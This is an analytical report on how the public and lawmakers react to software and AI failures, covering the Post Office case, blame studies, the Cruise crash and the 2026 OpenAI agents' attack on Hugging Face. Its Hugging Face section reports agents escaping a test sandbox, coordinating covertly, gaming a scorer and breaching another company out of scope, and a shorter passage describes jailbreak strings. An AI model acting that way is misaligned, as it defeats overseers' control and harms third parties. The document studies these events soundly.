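Lawmakers did not act as quickly on the presumption, which suggests that the drama may not have taught them a general lesson about software. In May 2022, the government had no plans to review the presumption (Parallel Parliament, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). In April 2024, when the bill to quash the convictions was already before Parliament, a minister still resisted reform, arguing that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

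The next government held a call for evidence from January to April 2025. In early 2026 a group of peers tried to abolish the presumption by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that defendants found it extremely difficult to prove a computer faulty. But she pointed out that computer evidence includes text messages, emails and medical records, and warned that the peers' first draft could bring the criminal courts to a standstill (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, replied at a later stage that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their courts still function.

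The peers withdrew their amendment on 10 March 2026, expecting the government to change the court rules instead. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* record that it approved draft changes on hearsay and direct evidence from computers for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee was wary of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer had worked. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, came into force in October but did not change the hearsay rules, and the presumption still stands.

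The delay suggests that public anger helped the people viewers had seen wronged far more than it helped future defendants. It doesn't prove that lawmakers misunderstood the problem. Quashing a list of old convictions is simpler than writing a rule that distinguishes an accounting system from a text message, and ministers who understand software well can still worry about court backlogs.

### What the two audiences needed to understand

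Both audiences could follow the dramas without knowing how to program. To follow *WarGames*, Reagan had to understand that someone could reach a computer through an ordinary telephone line, and that a system's owners might not know it was open. The film conveyed both points accurately. Reagan also asked whether the story was realistic, whereas many of the viewers Fulton and colleagues interviewed about hacking scenes judged realism by the jargon.

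Viewers of *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* had to accept that a computer can show an exact sum of money that is wrong. In an early scene, Jo Hamilton, who runs a village shop and post office, rings the helpline to report a shortfall of about £2,000. She follows the adviser's instructions, and the figure doubles. This happened to the real Hamilton. The scene explains very little about how Horizon worked, but it makes theft an absurd explanation, because the figure doubles without anyone touching the till.

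The scene also makes it hard to separate the effect of the characters from that of the technical explanation. The best evidence that the characters mattered more is that the High Court's 2019 judgment had already explained Horizon's faults in far more detail than the drama did, and Parliament did not respond with a law. The public's anger in January 2024 was also mostly about people. More than a million signed a petition for Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, to lose an honour, and she said she would give it back. No comparable campaign called for a change in the law of evidence. However, the drama reached far more people than the judgment and came in a quiet news week, which may also explain the stronger response.

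Sympathy for the main character of *WarGames* had little effect on the law. Lightman is likeable, means no harm and helps to prevent the war, yet Congress later criminalised much of what he does. Reagan asked about the computers rather than Lightman. So a drama's characters may get lawmakers' attention without determining their response, which depends more on the problem they recognise and on who is available to advise them.

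Good advice may be harder to get after an AI incident, since even the developers may be unable to explain what happened. The presumption would also be difficult to apply, because it concerns whether a computer was operating correctly, and the code behind the shop chatbot's mistaken refund was operating correctly.

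## Whom people blame when software fails, and how far they generalise

After a failure, people judge who was responsible and whether other systems are likely to fail in the same way. The first judgement need not determine the second. Someone who reads about the hospital agent that deleted patient records may blame the manager who gave it access, yet conclude that no hospital should use an agent. Another reader may be furious with the developer but think the deletion was a one-off.

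Experiments on trust suggest that people react strongly to software's mistakes, while several experiments on blame suggest that people blame software only lightly. Most of these experiments compare reactions to a machine with reactions to a person who fails in the same way. This isolates the effect of the machine, but it doesn't establish which reaction is proportionate.

### Losing confidence after a visible mistake

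*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how people react when they see an algorithm make mistakes. In the first of five experiments, 361 people forecast how well business students had done, using details from the students' applications, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Some participants saw how accurate the model was for 15 students, some saw how accurate they were themselves, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

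The model was more accurate, and across the five experiments 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw it do better. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In the first experiment, seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not clearly change people's confidence in themselves.

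Psychologists often measure such gaps in standard deviations, which take account of how widely people's answers vary. A gap of 0.5 means that the average person in one group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. The loss of confidence in the model works out at about 0.7 standard deviations in the first experiment and between 0.2 and 0.5 in three others. In one of those, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so vanity about their own forecasts doesn't fully explain the effect.

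Some of the lost confidence was deserved. In an experiment with 1,036 people, the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had seen the model's forecasts expected about 15, which was still too high but much closer. They were wrong, however, to prefer human forecasts, which had nearly twice the model's error. Even among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

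Participants also thought that people learn from mistakes better than the model does. That belief may matter, because *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites a later study in which a mistake reduced trust in an algorithm no more than it reduced trust in a person, if the algorithm could learn.

Algorithm aversion depends on people noticing a mistake, but a chatbot's false answer can look just like a true one. Participants in Chen and colleagues' second experiment usually agreed with the fictitious AI system Theta, although some of its answers were wrong. Someone might trust a chatbot too much in daily use, then too little after reading about one of its failures.

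### From one system to others

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people judged the model they had just watched. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people to test whether a failure also damages trust in other systems. In one, participants read a news story based on a real case in Arkansas. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her state-funded care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would make wrong calculations.

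The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues call this wider spread of doubt "algorithmic transference". The gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.65 standard deviations across their main experiments, and was near the low end in a sample matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. In another experiment, people who had read about an algorithm's failure were also slightly less willing to apply for disability benefits, even if they needed them, when their own state used an algorithm.

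Ignorance about AI doesn't seem to explain the effect, which also appeared among 202 people with training or jobs in technology. In a further experiment, 502 people took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and the gap was about the same for high and low scorers. But when participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common, the gap shrank from 0.9 points to 0.2 and was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

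In the main experiments, no group read about a system that had not failed, so participants may have distrusted algorithms more than people from the start. But a general dislike of algorithms would not easily explain why the gap disappeared once people learned that the systems were different.

The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, with 720 people, an immoral act by one chatbot lowered opinions of chatbots in general, and a human assistant's immoral act lowered opinions of human assistants by a similar amount. In the second, with 684 people, the culprit had a name and was described simply as "an AI" or "a human". The immoral act then lowered opinions of other AIs but not of other humans. Small changes in how a news story describes the culprit may therefore affect how far people generalise.

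### Less outrage at a machine

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* that people are less angry when a machine discriminates than when a person does. In one experiment, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the initial screening gave them low ratings. Participants' outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when a human resources specialist had done the screening and 61 when a self-learning algorithm had done it, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. The gap was 0.26 in a similar experiment with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population.

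This "outrage deficit" seems to arise mainly because participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the specialist. When they learned that the company that programmed the algorithm treated women badly, they were about as outraged as they were at a human. But describing an algorithm as having its own tastes and opinions made it seem more prejudiced without making people any angrier.

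People can reasonably feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. A recruiter who marks women down because he dislikes them has a bad motive that an algorithm probably lacks, even if the applicants suffer the same harm. But people under-react if they also excuse those who trained the algorithm or failed to test it.

The evidence is mixed on whether people excuse a company when its algorithm discriminates. In one of Bigman and colleagues' experiments, outrage at the company was 65 when an algorithm had discriminated and 60 when a person had, which was not a significant difference. When people compared two such companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly. In another experiment, people were less likely to find a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person.

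*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They held the organisation more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside company had. The Dutch may be unusually alert to the problem, because their government resigned in 2021 after the tax authority, which had used a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

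Bigman and colleagues also asked 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms to rate their knowledge of AI against that of the average Norwegian. Workers whose ratings were well below the group's average were about equally outraged by a biased algorithm and a biased person. Those with average ratings were less outraged by the algorithm, and this outrage deficit was larger among those who claimed to know more. Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, but this pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the deficit.

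### Cars with two drivers

Many cars now share the driving with a person, so both can be at fault in a crash. Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about invented crashes in which a pedestrian died. In the most important version, either the person or the car was driving and failed to avoid the pedestrian, and the other was supposed to step in but didn't. The 786 participants in one experiment rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale of blame and causal responsibility.

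The gap was smaller in tests that were closer to real life. It was 11 points when 375 people read a mock newspaper article about the crash, and only 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans did. In that sample, average ratings for both human and machine were between about 66 and 70. When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, people gave that one far more blame.

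Awad and Levine worry that the public will under-react to faults in automated cars, and that juries will put too little pressure on manufacturers. They compare this with the United States before the 1960s, when people blamed crashes on drivers and manufacturers had little legal reason to make cars that protected their occupants. The concern is plausible, but a gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for it. They also suggest that people could over-react if a car overrides a driver who was doing the right thing, because the car then gets most of the blame.

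People may put most of the blame for a crash on the driver, even when they accept that automation made the driver less able to avoid it. Participants did this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a study published in *Scientific Reports*.

After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver, who investigators said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had criticised Uber's safety practices as well as the driver's inattention.

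### Why people can blame a machine less and distrust it more

Blame depends largely on what someone intended and could have done differently, while predictions about other systems depend on how similar those systems are. If a recruiter in Leeds rejects women because he dislikes them, people have good reason to be angry with him but little reason to suspect a recruiter in Bristol. If an algorithm in Leeds rejects women, it may do so without ill will, but one in Bristol could have learned the same pattern from similar hiring records.

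Being less angry at an algorithm is therefore consistent with being more worried about others like it. Whether many people have both reactions is uncertain, because Bigman and colleagues measured outrage, while Longoni and colleagues measured generalising in different people who read about different failures. If many do, their reaction could be misdirected, with voters wanting limits on every AI system but not pressing for penalties against the managers who released a faulty one.

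### When generalising is reasonable

Longoni and colleagues describe algorithmic transference as overgeneralising, since government agencies buy software from different suppliers or build their own. But participants in most of their experiments didn't know whether two states used the same program, so someone could rate the second state's program as riskier than its clerk without any bias. As an invented example, suppose a clerk in the second state has a 30% chance of making serious errors, and so does a program unrelated to the faulty one. If there is a 20% chance that the second state bought the faulty program, and that program has a 90% chance of making serious errors there, the overall chance for the state's program is 42% (18% from the faulty program plus 24% from an unrelated one), compared with 30% for the clerk.

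The real Arkansas case was somewhere between a shared fault and an isolated one. The Verge reported that nearly half of US states used algorithms from the same group of designers, so people elsewhere had some reason to worry. But it also reported a mistake in how the Arkansas system coded cerebral palsy, which other states may not have made.

Generalising from one trained model's failure is most justified when the other systems are exact copies. If the shop's chatbot gives a refund because a customer mentions a funeral, every copy with the same model and instructions has the same weakness. Customers are likely to generalise too little when another shop's chatbot runs on the same model but has a different name and personality.

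Models from different companies can share faults too, because developers use similar methods and train them on much of the same text. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of characters that made chatbots answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. They developed the strings on freely available models, then tried them on commercial ones. The strings worked up to 84% of the time on two OpenAI models and 66% of the time on a Google model, but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude. A person who heard only about the OpenAI failures could not have known without a test that Google's model shared the fault and Claude mostly did not.

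Generalising from a benefits calculator to a chatbot, or from a chatbot to a driverless car, is harder to justify. Such systems may have little in common except the label "AI". A failure in one could still be evidence about the others if its cause was something they share outside the software, such as weak testing rules.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, then drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi followed its usual response and began pulling over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

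A human driver started the accident, but the software was at fault for the dragging. Engineers hired by Cruise concluded that an alert human would have realised there had been some kind of collision and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise made matters worse the next day, when its staff tried to show officials the full video but did not mention the dragging. Connection problems interrupted some of the showings. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but no deliberate plan to deceive them. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

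The fines that followed were all for withholding or misreporting information. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report. Regulators rely on companies' reports to work out whether a fault is rare, so a misleading report can put many more people at risk than one crash does. Someone who thinks only about the injury may feel that the penalties were for the wrong offence.

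Generalising from one Cruise taxi's crash to the company's other taxis was right, because they all ran the same software. In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software. The company estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Doubt spread much less to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet and ran driverless taxis in the same city with its own software. Regulators let Waymo keep operating. In February 2024 the utilities commission paused its request to expand to Los Angeles and areas south of San Francisco for further review, but approved it on 1 March. Some local officials objected, though those in San Francisco had already opposed both companies' growth before the crash.

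National opinion barely moved either. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, 68% of US drivers said they were afraid of fully self-driving cars in early 2023, and 66% said so in early 2024. The large rise, from 55% to 68%, had come the year before the crash. In San Francisco, polls by the local political group GrowSF found 44% support for driverless taxis in September 2023 and 67% in July 2025. By July 2025 many residents had ridden in Waymo's cars or seen them every day, so the polls cannot rule out a temporary loss of trust just after the crash. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

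## How people read the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Engineers who studied the Cruise crash could identify the step where the taxi's software went wrong. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was harder to explain, and people gave incompatible accounts of it. They called it a publicity stunt, a program obeying orders, an imitation of science fiction, corporate negligence or a real loss of control over AI. Most of these explanations depend on an assumption about how software works, so the attack helps test whether misunderstanding shapes reactions. The evidence comes from commentary, interviews and social media posts, which show which explanations people offered but not how many believed each one.

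### What happened

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to test how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. From 8 July, the agents found ways to reach the internet and each other, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. They took login details, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models it hosts.

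The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

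Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the way the instructions required. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the exercises. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer never made that check, so this effort did not improve their scores.

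OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators took no payment and wrote that they had flagged any important removals. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, so they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### A publicity stunt

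When Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, posted about the incident on Bluesky, one user replied that it was "basically a marketing pitch" to investors. Someone could believe this because they think a model breaks into a company only if its owner wants it to, or because they distrust AI companies. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, note that some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that sell it, which has led many people to see the warnings as marketing.

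The timing is strong evidence that the attack was not a stunt. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and announced this on 21 July.

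Much of that timeline comes from OpenAI. But Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who told Reuters that the company noticed nothing until after the FBI had heard about the hack. A post on X quoted by the blogger Weiß pointed out that if the hack were a stunt, either Hugging Face had lied to the police or OpenAI had deliberately exposed itself to a criminal case for publicity.

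A weaker charge is that the attack was real but OpenAI used it to advertise. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an apology second (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Klonick (2026) makes a similar argument in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* but rejects the idea that OpenAI staged anything.

The charge that OpenAI wanted publicity is harder to dismiss. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the incident as a partnership with Hugging Face and drew attention to its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". But a week later it explained that the more capable of the two models was a research prototype it had never planned to release, which made the incident a poor advertisement for a coming product. By late August it had also put its largest planned training run on hold, which would be a large sacrifice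 to make for publicity.

### A program doing what it was told

Another Bluesky user told Newton that the only intent in the attack came from the prompt. The reader in the hospital example who thought somebody must have typed a bad instruction held a similar view. Some experts said similar things. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The computer scientist Newport argued in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* that getting past restrictions and into servers is what such systems are for.

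They are partly right, since OpenAI acknowledged that the test told its models to attempt advanced hacking. But Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions allowed each agent to use only one particular weakness in its target and said that it would fail if it used any other. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many wrote that doing so was outside their task, then joined in anyway. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Instructions alone don't seem to explain what the agents did, since agents with the same kind of instructions behaved so differently.

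Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report. Readers therefore have to rely on the investigators' description of it.

Training seems to explain more of the model's behavior than the prompt does. OpenAI describes an earlier training exercise in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place that held the original and copied it. The training system gave the copy a high score, and OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training that led to the model behind most of the attack. Engineers didn't tell the model to cheat, but they had designed exercises that rewarded cheating.

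Newport also makes a more careful argument that holds up better. He notes that these models often produce strange plans, and that ExploitGym had already reported agents ignoring the weakness they were meant to use. On that view, OpenAI could not have predicted this particular attack, but it should have expected something to go wrong.

### Science fiction in the training data

A third user told Newton that the model wasn't sentient and had merely learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of AI companies, said in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that she thought the agents' messages resembled those on hackers' forums in the early 2000s. She wanted to know what data OpenAI had used.

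The published evidence doesn't show how much such material contributed, because the outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The agents may well have got words such as "swarm" and "collective" from old forums and novels. But they cannot only have been repeating what was in their training data, since they found security flaws that nobody had reported before, and most of their discussion was about how to pass one particular test.

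Newton replied that people should be more worried if models do act out the stories they learn from. The origin of the behaviour matters more for preventing the next attack. Developers might be able to remove hacker stories from the training data, but that would help little if the main cause was a scoring system that rewarded cheating. OpenAI's analysis of its own training points mostly to the scoring, and to earlier exercises that taught agents to work together.

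### Negligence

Some critics thought the talk of escaping machines was an excuse. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, told Straight Arrow that describing the AI as "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model. Hutchins called OpenAI "completely reckless". Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that an independent researcher whose hacking program escaped in this way would be in serious trouble. These critics assume that a model is a dangerous machine that its owner can control with ordinary precautions.

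OpenAI's own reports support much of this criticism. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the alarm to an ExploitGym test, which they decided they didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again.

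OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Other evidence makes OpenAI look less careless. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that tests of this kind were "totally normal". The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. Klonick wrote in July that "someone left the door open", which is too harsh a description of the test environment but a fair one of the monitoring.

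The critics have a weaker case about the word "rogue", which appears in neither OpenAI's first statement nor its August summary, though headlines and politicians used it freely. Still, in the first statement OpenAI said far more about what the models could do than about why it had taken so long to notice. It is also uncertain whether such wording protects a company, since the experiments on biased hiring algorithms gave mixed evidence on whether people excuse the company behind the algorithm.

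### A real loss of control

Newton took the attack as proof that companies don't fully control their most advanced models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for AI companies, told Kahn and Forlini it was clear evidence that society doesn't yet know how to build such agents safely. Newton and Hobbhahn both assume that training can give a model tendencies its developers did not choose and cannot reliably prevent.

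Newton disclosed at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Readers may want to treat his judgement of OpenAI with caution, but his conclusion doesn't depend on trusting him. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it, although agents recognised that the attack was out of scope.

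The loss of control was also temporary, and the agents' aims were narrow. OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening, and later shut down the research model. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that tampered with records were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

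Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Khlaaf replied in the PBS interview that the investigators had speculated from partial records. Evidence about one week in July cannot show which of them is right about how much worse the next incident could be.

The attack required both negligence and a loss of control. The agents might still have tried to break out if OpenAI had monitored the tests properly, but staff could have stopped them. The lack of monitoring would have done no harm if the agents had kept to their instructions. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, blames a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" as well as the model's behaviour, and Newton also holds the company responsible.

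Even Khlaaf's argument allows for both negligence and a loss of control. She compared the agents to a nuclear reaction, which can run out of control because people were negligent, without anyone concluding that the power plant is intelligent. Someone can agree with her that the agents had no intentions and still worry that the next agents will do something else that nobody asked for.

People who accept only one of the two explanations may support only part of the remedy. Klonick argues that lawmakers who picture an overpowering machine will turn to an off switch, when they should require independent audits, reporting and liability for harm to other companies. But auditing a company's procedures would not by itself make its models stay within their limits.

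### What "rogue" means

People disagreed partly about whether the agents had gone "rogue". Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, said the agents had not gone rogue, because they never developed an agenda of their own. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites a third definition, from the writer Samuel Hammond, which applies only to an AI that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. The attack meets Hobbhahn's definition but probably neither of the others.

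The Swedish commentator Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts nearly everything Buckley says about the events but finds the phrase "didn't go rogue" deeply misleading, because it sounds like "there is no need to worry". He compares the attack to a well-known thought experiment in which a very capable AI, told to make paperclips, destroys everything in its way to make more of them. That AI never replaces the goal it was given, so by Buckley's standard it would not be rogue either.

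A member of the public could therefore hear one expert say the agents went rogue and another say they did not, and never learn that the two agreed about what the agents had done.

### Disagreement among experts

People who understand software also disagreed, even about whether the attack might have been a stunt, so ignorance of software does not explain the dispute. Hedvig Kjellström, a professor of robotics at KTH in Stockholm, suggested in a newspaper interview that it might have been a stunt. When Haggstrom criticised this, an academic computer scientist wrote to him to defend the idea.

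The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* collected comments from six British specialists. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thought the general concern was "somewhat misplaced", because models had been finding unintended shortcuts for years and the real failure was the company's. Buckley agreed that this was not science fiction, but said the attack felt different from earlier uses of AI in hacking and that developers needed much stronger assumptions about containment. Daniel Card, of the professional body BCS, thought there was too little technical detail to draw firm conclusions.

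Khlaaf said that cybersecurity experts were the least alarmed. Some were calm, but Klonick quotes the head of information security at the financial technology company Plaid calling it "the most important day in information security". Saxe expected people to look back on it as a turning point.

Some of this disagreement seems to come from what each expert compared the attack with. The agents used mostly familiar methods, as someone who has investigated many break-ins may notice, but this time the victim was a real company, which may stand out to someone who has watched AI models cheat in laboratory tests.

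Knowledge may still affect how people interpret the attack, even though these experts disagreed. Journalists and press officers chose most of them, possibly because they disagreed. Someone can also be an authority on robots or networks without knowing much about how developers train language models, and most of the experts spoke in July, a month before the detailed reports appeared. But ignorance of what software is can't explain why a professor would suspect a stunt. Trust in the company and beliefs about what AI can do must also have affected how people interpreted the attack.

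### What the coverage got wrong

One company had lost control of some of its agents for several days, but some headlines went well beyond that. *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (Cluley, 2026) quotes one that read "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation." Newport cites an Associated Press story that joked about *The Terminator* before calling the attack a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who fear that AI could threaten humanity. Other headlines were plain and accurate. CNBC reported that OpenAI's models had broken out of a training environment to hack Hugging Face.

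Early coverage also made the attack sound smaller than it was. Many July reports described a single agent searching for the answers to a test, roughly as OpenAI's first statement suggested. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, wrote on 30 July that the newest details "cut against the panic", since the attack had been noisy and stoppable. Newport told worried readers that nothing fundamentally surprising or scary had happened. Four weeks later, the full reports described hundreds of agents working together and warning signs going back to May. Someone who followed the story only in July could have come away too frightened of a machine rebellion and not worried enough about how much OpenAI had missed.

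### The "NSA hacked" story

A month before the attack, people on social media had spread a much less accurate story, that an Anthropic model called Mythos had hacked the National Security Agency (NSA). The story began with a real quotation from a hearing on 11 June, where Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the government should require tests of advanced models before release. Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

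The Economist printed the remark on 14 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, it drew little notice for about a week, then went viral as a claim that Mythos had "hacked the NSA". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* found that some users had reworded it as the NSA confirming a breach, which the agency had not done. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, posted a correction on 21 June, saying that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats.

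The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) explains that intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their own classified networks in a red-team exercise, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had found some flaws within hours. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports the official's caveat that this did not mean the model could have exploited them in that time.

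Knowing how developers train AI models would not have protected anyone from the viral version, because the posts left out that the NSA had asked for the attack. Some of the mockery was also misleading. One analyst joked that Mythos would have to drive to the NSA's headquarters and find parking to reach computers with no outside connection. The joke rebuts the claim of an outside attack, but the agencies had already put the model inside, where it found real weaknesses.

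Even a catalogue of AI incidents repeated part of the error. A summary marked as AI-generated in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Implicated in NSA System Breach* (2026) mentions the red-team exercise but says it led the US government to ban exports of Anthropic's models. The government did impose export controls on 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, but Kahn and Forlini report that it did so because Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos.

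Rudd's reported words and the official's account still don't match, because breaking into a system takes more than finding a flaw in it. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies published the results in June, so outsiders could not tell how far Mythos got.

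## Does knowing more about AI raise support for regulation?

If ignorance distorts reactions to AI, people who know more about it should want different rules from people who know less. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, looked for such a difference among 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they asked people to rate their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average answer was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint of 4.

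People who got full marks on a short quiz about AI scored 0.257 points higher on support for regulation than other people of similar age, education, income, country and politics who saw AI as about equally risky. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (the standard error is 0.047), but it is small. Answers varied so widely that the average person with full marks supported regulation more strongly than only about 56% of the others.

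Other characteristics made more difference. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.634 points higher than people who saw it the other way round. People with high and low education differed by 0.661 points.

If public ignorance worsens reactions to AI incidents, learning about AI could either raise or lower support for regulation. It should raise support if ignorance makes people complacent and lower it if ignorance makes them panic. If ignorance does both, to different people or after different incidents, average support could stay the same even as many people's reactions improved.

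### What kind of regulation

Agreeing that AI "requires regulation" commits a person to very little, so Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of proposals. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Proposals to protect people from harm were 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen than proposals to promote innovation, while those from governments were only 2.9 points more likely to be chosen than those from technology firms.

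People with full marks on the quiz preferred safety over innovation about as strongly as everyone else, but they had a stronger preference for governments over firms as rule-makers. So knowledge, as this quiz measured it, was linked more closely to people's views on who should write the rules than to their views on how cautious the rules should be.

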